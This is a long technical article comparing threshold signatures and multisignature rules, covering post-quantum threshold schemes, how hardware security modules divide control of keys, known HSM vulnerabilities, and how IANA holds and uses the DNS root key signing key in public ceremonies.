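Signatures under a multisignature rule show which keys the signers used. A FROST signature by holders 1, 3 and 5 looks the same as one by holders 2, 3 and 4, or by one person who has the whole key, so outsiders can't even tell that there is a threshold. An organisation may like this privacy, but it makes abuse harder to investigate. Investigators of a bad threshold signature depend on the coordinator's records, whereas with a bad multisignature they have at least m keys to ask about, although a key's owner may be a victim of theft.

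Records of who took part in a signing session may be false. Crites and colleagues recommend authenticating the messages between participants. Without authentication, their security guarantee doesn't rule out a signature from a session that lists an honest holder who never took part. A dishonest quorum can also impersonate another holder, because any m shares determine all the others. Holders 1, 3 and 5 can work out that holder 2's share is 28 and produce correct responses in holder 2's name. Only a separate signature by each holder on their own messages would expose this. Under a multisignature rule, m dishonest holders can still authorise anything, but they can't sign as another holder.

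Threshold signatures have the advantage when holders change, because the remaining holders can refresh their shares without updating any of the million electricity meters. With a multisignature rule, every meter needs a new list of keys. In Qin and colleagues' system, the operator edits the list on each robot. A manufacturer could instead design the meters to accept a new list signed by a quorum of the old keys.

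Threshold signatures also work with meters already in use that can check only one signature under one key. A multisignature rule needs software that can store several keys and count valid signatures, but it lets the key holders use different algorithms and devices from different manufacturers, so one flaw is less likely to expose all their keys.

### Standards

The FROST specification by Connolly and colleagues represents the consensus of a research group, and they note that it "is not a standard". NIST still lists its notes on threshold Schnorr signatures as a draft from August 2022.

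NIST is collecting proposals for many kinds of threshold schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), issued in January 2026, sets out the final terms. The call is intended to help "collect reference materials on advanced cryptography" (NIST, 2025), rather than to choose a winner. By October 2026, research teams had presented 60 preliminary proposals in three rounds, including FROST and at least three schemes for post-quantum signatures in NIST's own format. Full submissions, with specifications, open-source code and test results, are still to come, and NIST has not yet confirmed the deadlines.

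### Threshold signatures that resist quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem, which would break both FROST and ordinary Schnorr signatures. NIST's main replacement, ML-DSA, uses a similar equation in which the response is a nonce plus the challenge times the private key, but the nonce and the key are long lists of small numbers. The response must also be small. If it falls outside certain limits, the signer discards it and tries again, because publishing it could reveal something about the key.

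This causes two problems for a group. Shamir's shares and Lagrange weights can be any size up to ML-DSA's modulus of 8,380,417, and a small nonce can't hide such large numbers. Much more random noise would hide them, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) puts the resulting signatures at about 17 kB, five times the standard size and in a format that standard verifiers don't accept. The holders also have to agree whether to discard an attempt without revealing it to one another.

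*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, uses the same idea as the scientists' 462 padlocks. For a 4-of-6 threshold, it splits the key into 20 small pieces that add up to it, and gives each possible group of three holders a different piece. Any four holders then have all the pieces between them and need no Lagrange weights. In each signing attempt, each of the four signers computes a response from five pieces and withholds it if it would leak information. All four must succeed in the same attempt, so the signers run several attempts in parallel.

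The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of holders, and a joint signing attempt is less likely to succeed as the threshold rises. Celi and colleagues recommend at most six holders. In their tests, one attempt took 27 milliseconds between Taipei and Seoul and 751 milliseconds with four signers in Taipei, Virginia and London. In the worst case, the data per person for each attempt reaches about 6 MB with seven holders and about 70 MB with eight. A low threshold requires much less data, around 200 kB for 3-of-7.

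*Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, keeps Shamir's shares and uses general techniques for computing on secret data. The scheme works with any number of holders but requires an honest majority of participants and many more message exchanges.

*TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) reduces the exchanges to two by doing most of the checking on nonces before the message is known. The drawback is that every signature leaks a little information. The group's nonce is a sum of several random numbers, and such sums cluster around the middle, just as two dice total seven more often than two. Kao and Chang prove that in any scheme that reveals such a sum and matches the ML-DSA standard exactly, an attacker can recover the key after about a billion signatures at the middle security level. Their shortcut causes a second leak, so they require a new key after about 16,000 signatures. The security they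 claim up to that limit relies partly on a model, and the security they can prove without it is well below the usual target.

| Scheme | Number of holders | Dishonest signers it withstands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | Up to 6 recommended | Any number below the threshold | 21 kB to about 1 MB per holder for each signature |
| Bienstock and colleagues | Any | Fewer than half | With five parties, 23 exchanges and 1.5 MB each, or 79 exchanges and 0.7 MB, plus preparation |
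| Kao and Chang | Any | Fewer than half in the version without trusted hardware | Two exchanges after preparation, and a new key after about 16,000 signatures |

For a signing root, most of these drawbacks are minor. A root that signs a hundred times a year would take more than 160 years to reach Kao and Chang's limit, though a service that signs fifty times a day would reach it in eleven months and then need a new trust anchor. A bigger concern is that the schemes are new, so a mistake in their security analysis might not be found until the key is in use. A multisignature rule avoids this risk, because each holder makes an ordinary ML-DSA signature of about 2.4 kB and the verifier checks several of them.

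### Why many roots still use one key in one device

With joint signing, each holder needs a computer that can store a share, generate good random numbers and accurately display what it is about to sign. Someone has to protect and maintain each machine for as long as the root lasts. A holder who only has to bring a smart card or a safe key to a meeting needs much less equipment. Filming is also easier with one device in one room than with five machines in different cities.

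FROST can't produce the RSA signatures that many existing roots use. Other threshold schemes can, but a hardware security module may not release its key for splitting. Celi and colleagues show how to split an existing ML-DSA key without changing the public key. This method weakens the key by 7 to 12 bits, which could make an attack roughly a hundred to four thousand times easier. Whoever splits an existing key has the whole key while doing so, and must then convince everyone else that no copy remains. Generating a new key jointly avoids this, but every device then needs a new trust anchor.

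The unfinished standards presumably matter too, since an ordinary signature from an approved device is easier to defend to auditors. The extra protection from joint signing is mainly that the operator doesn't have to trust a single device and its manufacturer with the whole key. That benefit may look small for a root that signs only a few times a year in front of witnesses.

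## What hardware security modules split, and what they keep whole

In most HSM deployments, the signing key stays whole, either inside the device or in an encrypted file that only such a device can open. The owner splits either the credential that activates the device or the wrapping key, which encrypts other keys for backup or transport. The cards that officers bring to a signing session are therefore usually not pieces of the signing key, though people often describe them that way. Pooling these cards doesn't reconstruct the signing key, so the key is lost if the device and every backup are destroyed.

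### From key generation to signature

Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Management Guide* (2026) describes a typical arrangement of one or more HSMs, two kinds of smart card and encrypted files. Operator cards control key use, and administrator cards control recovery and replacement. With a 3-of-5 set of operator cards, a signing key goes through these steps.

1. The device generates a random 256-bit secret, splits it with Shamir's scheme and writes one share to each of five cards.
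2. It generates the signing key pair. It then encrypts the private key under a key derived from the 256-bit secret, and the host computer stores the result as an ordinary file.
3. On the day of signing, three officers insert their cards in turn. The device reassembles the secret and decrypts the private key in its own memory.
4. The host sends data, and the device returns an ordinary signature.
5. When someone takes the last card out of the reader, the device removes the private key from its memory.

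The threshold here is mathematical. Two cards reveal nothing about the secret, so a thief with two cards and a copy of the file can't decrypt the key, even after breaking into an idle device. This protection ends at step 3, where altered firmware could keep a copy of the decrypted key, as an altered cheque-signing machine could in Shamir's example.

The device also doesn't require three cards again for each signature. If it can sign a hundred times a second, a host that stays connected for an hour can obtain 360,000 signatures with one quorum. Only the last card has to stay in the reader, and the officers can take the others to another device, so five cards can keep the key loaded in three devices at once. Owners can also choose "persistent" cards, which leave the key loaded after the last card is removed, until a time limit expires or the application disconnects. Entrust warns that the system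 can check whether someone may use a key but not whether the message they sign is accurate.

A key in an HSM may not require a quorum. Entrust's customers can choose keys that need no card, for example for a web server that has to restart unattended. Owners of Thales' Luna HSMs choose between passwords and physical tokens, and Thales' *Multifactor Quorum Authentication* lists dual control as unavailable with passwords.

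### When the device does the counting

Some HSMs hold everything they need to execute a command, but their firmware blocks it until enough people approve. In AWS Key Management Service, each HSM stores a list of operators with their public keys and a list of quorum rules for its commands. This resembles a multisignature rule, with the HSM as the verifier.

When firmware enforces the approval rules, the owner can require two approvals for one command and four for another, and can replace an operator by editing a list. But an attacker who alters the firmware, or finds a bug that bypasses the check, can use the key without any operator's approval. If the key is instead split into shares with a mathematical threshold, the same attacker has to wait for a quorum to load it.

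With Thales's tokens, it also matters which device reassembles the secret. The owner can divide the login secret for each role among up to 16 tokens. In the documentation for Luna version 7.3, Thales's *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* says that a separate keypad, the PIN entry device, reassembles the secret. The HSM "is unaware of secret sharing" and receives only the complete secret. According to the current edition of the same page, however, the HSM receives the individual pieces and checks that they belong to the right secret and that nobody has presented the same piece twice.

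In both designs, fewer tokens than the threshold are useless, so the threshold is enforced mathematically. But in the older design, someone who had tampered with the keypad could record the whole login secret the first time an honest quorum used it. The device's security certificate doesn't cover that risk. Thales's (2024) policy document for the Luna K7 module excludes any feature that the keypad, the host appliance or the client software enforces.

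### From backup to restored device

The YubiHSM 2, a small HSM made by Yubico, backs up a signing key by encrypting it under a wrapping key and exporting the result. Yubico's *Key Splitting and Key Custodians* recommends dividing the wrapping key among custodians with Shamir's scheme. If the device fails, a quorum of custodians restores the wrapping key to a replacement device, which can then decrypt the backup and hold the whole signing key. The threshold protects only the backup, and anyone who can log in to the working device can use the signing key without the custodians.

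With Entrust's system, the files on the host are encrypted, so the owner can include them in the nightly backup. A replacement device lacks the master key that all the owner's devices share. The recovery data for that key is also on the host, encrypted under keys split among the administrator cards. Once a quorum of administrators insert their cards, the new device loads the master key, and the old files and operator cards work again.

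By default, the system stores a second encrypted copy of the material that the operator cards protect, so that administrators can replace a lost set of cards. If signing takes five of nine operators but recovery takes two of three administrators, two administrators with a device and the files can make themselves a new set of operator cards, which lowers the threshold against theft to two. The owner can turn this option off only when first setting up the system, and if it is off, losing too many operator cards means losing the key.

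Old administrator cards still work with old backup tapes after the owner issues a new set, so Entrust recommends erasing the old cards at once. Old shares pose the same risk after a refresh.

Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), one group of outsiders activates the devices, and a separate group of outsiders, with a higher threshold, holds shares of the key that protects the backups.

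### Cloning between devices

Luna HSMs can also copy keys directly from one device to another, which Thales calls cloning. Both devices need the same domain secret, which the owner sets when initialising a device or partition (a separately controlled section of the device) and can split among several tokens. According to Thales' *Domain Planning and Key Cloning*, the officer in charge must also have credentials for both partitions, and the settings on both must permit the copy.

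In the newer version of the protocol, each device generates a one-time key pair and signs the public half with a key traceable to the factory. The devices use these pairs to agree on a shared value, then combine it with the domain secret to derive the keys that protect the transfer. A device with a different domain secret derives different keys and can't read what it receives.

So cryptography keeps the signing key within the group of devices that share a domain secret. Within that group, only firmware enforces the other rules, and firmware can be changed. In firmware version 7.7.3 and earlier for the USB model, a partition had a single domain, which could not be changed without destroying the keys. Thales presents this as an assurance that a key has never been outside its original domain. From version 7.9.2, an owner can give a partition up to three domains, so keys can be cloned between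 partitions that originally shared no domain. This makes it easier to move keys to new equipment, but the old assurance now depends on which firmware the device runs and what its administrators have done.

Each clone also holds the complete key. An owner with three cloned devices has the same problem as one who keeps full copies in three safes, although the devices are harder to open.

| Arrangement | What the owner divides | What enforces the quorum | What an attacker who controls the device still needs |
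|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust operator cards | Secret that decrypts the stored key | Mathematics | One session in which a quorum loads the key |
| Entrust administrator cards | Keys to the recovery data | Mathematics | One session in which a quorum presents its cards |
| Thales login tokens | Login secret for a role | Mathematics | One login by a quorum |
| Thales domain tokens | Domain secret | Mathematics outside the device, firmware inside it | A login, but no domain tokens |
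| Yubico custodian shares | Wrapping key for backups | Mathematics | No shares, because the signing key is already in the device |
| AWS quorum rules | Nothing | Firmware | No approvals |

### Detecting tampering and erasing keys

An HSM has to resist attackers who have physical access to it. In both the nShield 5s and the Luna K7, hard epoxy covers the circuits, so anyone who tries to reach them is likely to leave marks or destroy the board. Someone has to check for those marks, and Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) calls for monthly inspection.

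Both devices also monitor their temperature and supply voltage. The nShield 5s shuts down if its temperature falls below 2°C or rises above 95°C, or if its supply voltage is outside the range of 8 to 14.5 volts. These limits matter because attackers can exploit the errors a chip makes under abnormal conditions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack that disturbs the voltage at the exact moment a chip checks the signature on its firmware. The check can then wrongly succeed, and the chip runs the attacker's code.

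A device that stores many keys is hard to erase quickly. The Luna K7 can encrypt all its sensitive data under one 256-bit key kept in a separate memory. When the device receives a decommissioning signal, it erases that key and the encrypted data becomes unreadable. If the temperature goes out of range or the voltage rises too high, it erases another internal key, clears its working memory and restarts. Its temperature and voltage sensors work only while the power is on.

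Some certified devices don't erase their secrets when someone breaks in. Entrust lists only one way to wipe all the unprotected secrets on the nShield 5s, which is a reset command from an operator. A thief who opened one might find the master key, but would still need a quorum of cards to get the signing keys that those cards protect.

Thales relies on a similar second barrier. Its *Security* acknowledges that a well-equipped laboratory might get into a stolen module, but says the thief couldn't decipher the contents without the password or tokens. This barrier helps when a stolen module is still locked, but does little against an attack on one that is signing.

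### What the FIPS levels test

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has four security levels. Its third edition, FIPS 140-3, replaced FIPS 140-2 in 2019. Level 4 of FIPS 140-2 requires an envelope around the whole module that detects penetration from any direction and immediately erases all unencrypted secret keys. Level 4 also requires protection against extremes of temperature and voltage.

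FIPS 140-3 extends the temperature and voltage requirements to level 3, but requires the complete protective envelope and protection against deliberately induced faults only at level 4. A FIPS 140-3 level 3 device can therefore have weaker physical protection than a FIPS 140-2 level 4 device, although IANA's policy now accepts either for the root key.

Testing laboratories check, among other things, that a device computes approved algorithms correctly, that its roles and interfaces match the documentation, and that its coating stays hard when hot or cold. This testing has four limits that matter for a signing root.

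- **Side channels.** These are leaks through timing, power use or radio emissions. Both the Entrust and the Thales policies mark this section "not applicable", and Thales explains that the relevant NIST document didn't yet contain any requirements.
- **Surrounding equipment.** The Luna certificate leaves out the keypad and any extra software that the owner loads onto the module.
- **Programming errors.** A device can give the right answer to every test and still mishandle a malformed command.
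- **Later versions.** A certificate applies to specific firmware, such as 7.8.4 for the Luna K7. An owner who installs an urgent fix may have to run an uncertified version until the laboratory catches up.

A certificate's status is also easy to misread. NIST uses "revoked" for a validation that is no longer valid, and "historical" for one that is more than five years old or has been overtaken by a change in the programme. US agencies should not put a device with a historical certificate into a new system, but can still buy one for an existing system. Under NIST's schedule for the move to FIPS 140-3, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates become historical after 21 September 2026. A device can therefore lose its active status without anyone having found a fault in it, and may have a serious fault while its certificate is still active.

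### Certified devices that failed

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues disclosed a flaw known as ROCA in a code library by the chip maker Infineon. An RSA public key is the product N of two large primes, and the primes must be unpredictable. To save time, the library built each prime in the form

p = kM + (65537<sup>a</sup> mod M),

where M is the product of many small primes and only k and a are random. Multiplying two such primes gives a number that leaves the remainder 65537<sup>a+b</sup> after division by M, where b is the second prime's exponent. Almost no properly generated key has a remainder that is a power of 65537, so anyone could recognise a weak key from its public half in a fraction of a second.

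The structure also left so few possibilities for each prime that an attacker could work out the private key. For a 2048-bit key, the researchers estimated that this would take one processor core about 140 years in the worst case, or a thousand cores some seven weeks. The flaw affected smart cards, security tokens and the security chips in many laptops, including certified products and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. New firmware stopped the devices from making more weak keys but couldn't repair existing ones, which owners had to replace. Dividing control of the key would not have helped, because the attack needed only the public key. For a signing root, replacing the key would have meant installing a new trust anchor in every device.

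The Donjon, the security research team of the cryptocurrency wallet company Ledger, broke into a certified HSM in 2019. Memory errors in the code that processes commands let the team take control without logging in and extract keys and administrators' credentials. A second flaw, in the check on firmware signatures, let them install modified firmware that survived later updates. The manufacturer, which they didn't name, released corrected firmware. An attack like this completely defeats a quorum rule enforced by firmware, and it defeats one enforced mathematically as soon as a quorum unlocks the key.

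In 2024 the French security firm NinjaLab showed that another Infineon library leaked information about private keys through its timing. An attacker had to open the device and measure its radio emissions during signing. The flaw affected older YubiHSM 2 devices, among others. Yubico switched to its own code in new devices, but owners couldn't update the ones they already had.

Public vulnerability records from December 2025 describe flaws in Entrust's network-attached nShield appliances, which house an HSM in a larger case. Someone with physical access could open the case without visibly disturbing its tamper label and reach a debugging connector on the appliance's management board. The records list software releases up to 13.6.11, and release 13.7, as affected. The flaws were in the equipment around the epoxy-covered HSM, which is a reason to guard the whole appliance.

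### The manufacturer's place in the arrangement

Every HSM owner depends on a signing root that belongs to someone else. The Luna K7 ships with a Thales certificate for verifying firmware updates, and Thales controls the matching private key. Entrust's devices check their firmware with Entrust's public keys. Anyone who stole either company's private signing key could sign firmware that its devices would accept, but would still have to get it installed. A mathematical threshold is useful here too. According to Entrust, the owner has to reload the master key after a firmware upgrade, and on some models this takes a quorum of administrator cards. Malicious firmware would then have no keys until the administrators supplied them, and the administrators might do so without realising anything was wrong.

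The owner also depends on the manufacturer staying in business. A device that never releases a private key in usable form stops a thief from copying it, but may also stop the owner from moving it to another manufacturer's device. Thales' *Domain Planning* presents it as an advantage that keys will exist only in the owner's own Thales HSMs. Entrust stores key files in a proprietary format, and a failed device must be replaced with one of the same type. AWS CloudHSM, which rents customers their own HSMs, allows keys to move only between clusters created from the same backup, because each transfer needs a secret key that can't be exported.

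The manufacturer of the HSMs that hold the domain name system's root key left the market, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) noted that the devices couldn't export the key to another vendor's HSMs.

An owner can prepare in three ways. Spare devices give the owner more time, but their batteries and components age in storage. A backup in a format that other manufacturers' devices can read allows migration, but anyone who obtains it and a quorum of wrapping-key shares can decrypt the key on an ordinary computer outside any HSM. The owner could also keep the spare key pair that Barker and Barker suggest on another manufacturer's device, which avoids exporting anything but leaves two signing roots to guard. The owner has to set up the backup or spare key pair before the original device fails, and when generating the key may already have to decide whether to allow export.

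## How the domain name system's root key is held and used

The domain name system works downwards from a single root. To find the address of www.example.org, a resolver (a lookup server, often run by an internet provider) asks a root server where the .org servers are, then asks a .org server where the example.org servers are, and then asks an example.org server for the address. Originally a resolver had no reliable way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, a set of extensions, adds signatures that let a resolver check that an answer came from the right source and that nobody altered it on the way. The signatures also cover responses stating that a name doesn't exist. They don't keep lookups private, and according to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), they can't establish which person or company is behind a name.

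### One key for the data and one for the keys

Each level of the system authenticates the key of the level below it. The root's data include a hash of the key for .org, and .org's data include a hash of the key for example.org. Wijayatunga (2026) notes in *Root Zone KSK Rollover* that the root has no parent to authenticate its key.

The root uses two key pairs. The zone signing key (ZSK) signs the data, so it has to be available whenever the data change. The key signing key (KSK) signs only the set of public keys in use at the root. A resolver uses the public half of the KSK, its trust anchor, to check that set of keys, and then uses the ZSK from the set to check the data.

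One key could do both jobs, but it would be in use every day and, like any signing root, very hard to replace. Duane Wessels of Verisign notes in *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) that the first KSK was used for eight years before ICANN replaced it. A new ZSK needs only the KSK's signature, and Verisign introduces one every three months.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and numbers, is responsible for the KSK. Its affiliate PTI does the work, usually under the older name IANA. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, maintains the root's data and holds the ZSK. No one may take part in controlling both keys.

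This separation restrains Verisign more than it restrains ICANN. Resolvers accept a ZSK only if the KSK has approved it, and under IANA's key management policy each approval is valid for at most 21 days. But whoever controls the KSK can approve their own ZSK and forge all the root's data without Verisign's help. They would still have to deliver the forgeries to their victims, for example by intercepting lookups.

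### Who holds what

IANA keeps the KSK in HSMs at two facilities, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Each has spare devices and everything else needed to sign, so either could operate without the other. When IANA generates a new KSK at one site, trusted staff, who should not travel together, carry encrypted backups to the other. IANA can't start using the key until backups are in the safes at both sites. If anyone loses track of a package on the way, the key inside counts as compromised.

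IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among these people:

| Role | Number of people | What each person holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | At least 2 for each facility | A guard key that every safe deposit box needs as well as its own key |
| Internal witness | At least 2 for each facility | Half of the access rights to the ceremony room and safe room |
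| Controller of the equipment safe | 2 at each facility | The combination to the safe with the HSMs and backups |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 2 at each facility | The combination to the safe with the deposit boxes |
| Crypto officer | 7 at each facility | The key to one deposit box |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 in all | One share of the wrapping key |

The first four roles belong to people who work for ICANN or PTI. The crypto officers and share holders are volunteers from the technical internet community, and they must be independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign.

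The safe room is a cage inside the ceremony room. An administrator and an internal witness must enter it together, and both must stay while anyone is inside. Neither knows the combinations to the safes. The controllers do, but they need an escort to enter the cage, as do the system administrators, who look after the equipment and the codes that program the door locks.

A crypto officer takes home only a metal key, which fits one deposit box in the credentials safe. Opening the box also requires the administrator's guard key. The box holds the officer's smart cards, or USB tokens for newer devices, in a sealed bag that stays at the facility between ceremonies. Any three of a facility's seven officers can activate its devices, and nobody may be an officer at both facilities. ICANN also requires three officers to be present before anyone opens any box, so a thief can't reach the credentials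 with one officer's key alone.

Each of the seven recovery key share holders keeps a share of the wrapping key in a sealed bag, in a bank deposit box or somewhere similar, and must prove once a year that they still have it. Any five of them can rebuild the wrapping key, but the encrypted backups it decrypts are in the equipment safes. Five dishonest share holders would therefore also need an administrator, an internal witness and a controller to get them a backup.

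With the newer Thales devices, each backup is itself an HSM, and the share holders have shares of the domain secret instead of a wrapping key. ICANN also allows five of seven crypto officers to rebuild this secret, so the two groups of volunteers are less separate than with the older Keyper devices.

ICANN estimates that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. In the routine case, with two people in each of the four staff roles at a facility, the chance that every role includes at least one dishonest person is 0.0975<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.009%. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying these gives roughly one in three million, which is consistent with ICANN's estimate.

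This assumes that people become dishonest independently, which is doubtful for four people who work for the same organisation. If ICANN wanted to misuse the key, or a government compelled it to, its staff might all go along. The chance of misuse would then be the officers' 0.38%. So nearly all of the protection against misuse by ICANN as a whole comes from the volunteer officers.

### A PIN that everyone knows

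IANA requires the PIN on every officer's smart card to be 11223344. It presumably decided against secret PINs because the cards stay in sealed bags in locked boxes, so they need less protection than cards that owners carry around and might lose, and because officers could forget their PINs. An officer may use a card only once or twice a year, and if five of the seven forgot their PINs, nobody could activate the devices at that site. ICANN (2024) confirmed that the newer Thales tokens would have no PIN.

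The HSM can't identify who inserted a card, so anyone with three of the cards and the device could activate it. The officers' control therefore depends on their box keys and on the other people in the room. The boxes can be forced open without the keys, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill them open on camera in an emergency.

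### A ceremony from start to finish

IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists a session roughly every three months, usually at alternating sites. The session described in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* took place in El Segundo on 12 August 2026 to approve the zone signing key for October to December and to destroy two old hardware security modules. IANA scheduled it for 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. and kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

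A month or two before the ceremony, Verisign sends IANA a signing request, a file with the public keys for the next quarter. IANA computes the file's hash and checks it with Verisign by a separate route, such as a telephone call. IANA's security staff also write the script, which sets out each step of the ceremony.

A signing ceremony needs at least nine people: an administrator, two internal witnesses, a controller for each of the two safes, a system administrator and three crypto officers. The administrator and a witness let the others in. One controller opens the equipment safe so that the HSM, a laptop and the disc with the laptop's operating system can be taken out. The other opens the credentials safe, where each officer unlocks a box together with the administrator.

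Everything important is stored in a numbered, tamper-evident bag that participants signed and sealed at an earlier session. They can check the bag's number and the serial number of the device inside against the earlier record. An intruder who tore the bag would need a duplicate with the same number and signatures, though an intact seal doesn't prove that nobody touched the contents.

The laptop used in the ceremony starts from a read-only disc and has no connection to any outside network. The administrator sets its clock and the wall clock by hand, to within three minutes of the correct time. One cable carries data between the laptop and the HSM, and another carries a log of what the HSM does.

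To activate the HSM so that it can use the KSK, three officers insert their credentials one at a time. At least three officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active.

Someone plugs in a USB stick containing Verisign's signing request. The signing program checks that the request was signed with the current zone signing key (ZSK), which shows that the sender has the private half, and looks for evidence that the request follows from the previous one. It then displays the file's hash as 32 words, one for each byte. At a ceremony in 2022, the list began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur".

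A Verisign employee, after proving their identity and employment, reads out the words that represent the hash of the file Verisign sent, while everyone else follows on the screen. If someone had replaced the file on IANA's server with one containing their own key, the words read aloud would differ from those on the screen. The check would not catch a file that an intruder changed at Verisign before anyone computed the hash, because both lists of words would then describe the same bad file.

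When the administrator tells the program to go ahead, it divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and signs a set of keys for each. Every signature is valid for 21 days. For the last quarter of 2022, the first signature was valid from 1 to 22 October and the second from 11 October to 1 November. The overlap gives Verisign time to move from one signature to the next.

At Ceremony 62, the signing program ran four times. IANA was about to replace the KSK, and the extra runs produced signatures that Verisign could use if the replacement had to be delayed or reversed.

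The signed key sets go onto a USB stick, and IANA usually sends them to Verisign the next day. Three officers can deactivate the HSM with their credentials. ICANN prefers them to use credentials that weren't used to activate it, which presumably helps find faulty cards early. The participants then seal the equipment and credentials in new bags, record the bag numbers and lock everything away.

The administrator copies the ceremony logs onto at least two portable storage devices. One copy stays with the signing equipment and another goes to a secure site elsewhere. IANA reviews the logs after each ceremony and keeps them for at least ten years.

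The signing takes up little of each session, according to the logs from Ceremony 62 and from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* and *Root KSK Ceremony 61*. All times are in UTC.

| Ceremony in 2026 | Scheduled start | Device log begins | First signing run begins | Last signing run begins | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 11 February, El Segundo | 18:00 | 19:10 | 20:06 | 20:18 | 3 |
| 61, 30 April, Culpeper | 17:00 | 18:03 | 18:43 | 18:54 | 3 |
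| 62, 12 August, El Segundo | 20:00 | 21:12 | 22:01 | 22:17 | 4 |

At Ceremony 62, the first run began about two hours after the scheduled start, and the last began 16 minutes after that. Participants spend most of the session getting the equipment out, checking it and putting it away.

Ceremonies often depart from the script. A crypto officer wrote on the blog of LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first without an exception in their two years in the post. An exception can be a failed card, a software fault or a safe that won't open. IANA records each one as an incident. The administrator alone decides what to do, after consulting an internal witness. The officers' main power at that point is to refuse to continue.

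### What outsiders can check

The ceremony is public. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*, a few observers can attend in person, and anyone can read the draft script beforehand and watch the live broadcast. For Ceremony 62, IANA published the script with the participants' notes, footage from three cameras, the logs, and certificates for the destroyed HSMs. Foley (2026), one of IANA's key managers, announced the files from Ceremony 60 eight days after the event.

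Different parts of this record can reveal different kinds of misconduct. Viewers can follow the script during the ceremony and notice any unexplained step. Someone who becomes suspicious years later can review the footage. IANA publishes the laptop's operating system with its hash, so anyone can examine the software and check that the ceremony used the same version. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Software Maintenance Procedure* (2025) describes the design of the signing program, and ICANN requires an outside review of its critical parts. Anyone can also compare the keys in the signing log with those the root servers later publish.

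Few people will do any of this for a routine session. Outside witnesses are more likely to pay attention, because they are in the room and have to attest that the ceremony followed the procedure. The crypto officers have more power than the witnesses because they can withhold their credentials.

An accounting firm independent of ICANN, PTI and Verisign also audits the controls on the buildings, the keys and the signing each year. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025), the audit also covers how IANA manages its documents. The auditors are not allowed to help control the KSK. However, the audited organisation pays for the work, as is normal, and its management decides how to correct any faults.

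None of this shows what happens inside the HSM. If faulty or malicious firmware generated a predictable key, the ceremony would look normal on film. If someone copied the KSK and used it elsewhere, IANA's logs would not record those signatures, and the thief could show forged data only to selected victims. The public record is good evidence of what people did in the room, but much weaker evidence that no other copy of the key exists.

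ICANN keeps signatures for future key sets confidential until Verisign publishes them. If they were released earlier, someone who had stolen a ZSK could combine it with those signatures and keep using it until the end of the quarter, even after Verisign had replaced it.

### The story of the seven key holders

There are 21 volunteers: seven crypto officers at each of the two facilities and seven recovery key share holders. The officers have keys to boxes, and the share holders have shares of a secret that protects backups. None of them holds a piece of the KSK, despite a popular story that seven people hold the keys to the internet and could meet to shut it down or restart it.

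ICANN counts at least seven people from four roles who must cooperate to reach and activate an HSM, which may add to the confusion about the number seven. Only three of them are volunteers. The others are an administrator, an internal witness and the controllers of the two safes. Seven volunteers acting on their own would have no HSM, no backup and no access to the building.

If the KSK's signatures expired, resolvers that check them would start to reject answers, and names would stop working for their users. Resolvers that don't check signatures would carry on as before, as would connections that don't need a name lookup, so the KSK does not switch the internet on and off. Someone misusing the KSK would be more likely to forge answers that send particular people to the wrong place.

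### The 2010 design and its critics

ICANN, Verisign and the US Department of Commerce designed the arrangement, with advice from internet engineers elsewhere. In April 2010 Richard Lamb of ICANN proposed giving outside volunteers a part in controlling the key. The next month, *Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremonies Guide* (Schlyter, Ljunggren and Lamb, 2010) defined the roles of ceremony administrator, safe controller, system administrator and internal witness, all of which IANA still uses.

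At IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 1*, held in Culpeper on 16 June 2010, participants generated the first KSK and approved the first ZSK for regular use. CircleID's *First Root Zone DNSSEC KSK Ceremony* (2010) announced that observers could watch by closed-circuit video from an adjacent room. ICANN (2010) described the aim as "widespread confidence throughout the technical Internet community" that the signed root would protect users from false information. Operators around the world had to decide whether to install the new trust anchor, and a private session among ICANN's staff would have given them little reason to install it.

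Much of the ceremonies' formality has a practical purpose, although one criticism is that they are theatre. Wessels concedes in the CircleID article that a ceremony may seem a strange way to perform a technical task, and explains that the word refers to the formality of the event. The nonsense words that participants read out make it easy for everyone in the room to compare two long numbers, and the plastic bags they initial show whether anyone has handled the equipment since the last session. A fixed script also makes departures easier to notice. The criticism is stronger if participants grow so used to the routine that they stop paying attention. Recorded exceptions are some evidence that participants still report what goes wrong, though not that they notice everything.

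The cost is also open to criticism. ICANN acknowledged "considerable effort and investment" before the first signature, and each session now brings together at least nine people for signing that may take 16 minutes. IANA also maintains two guarded facilities, each with its own equipment. But as more people rely on the key, a theft would do more harm, while protecting the key doesn't become more expensive.

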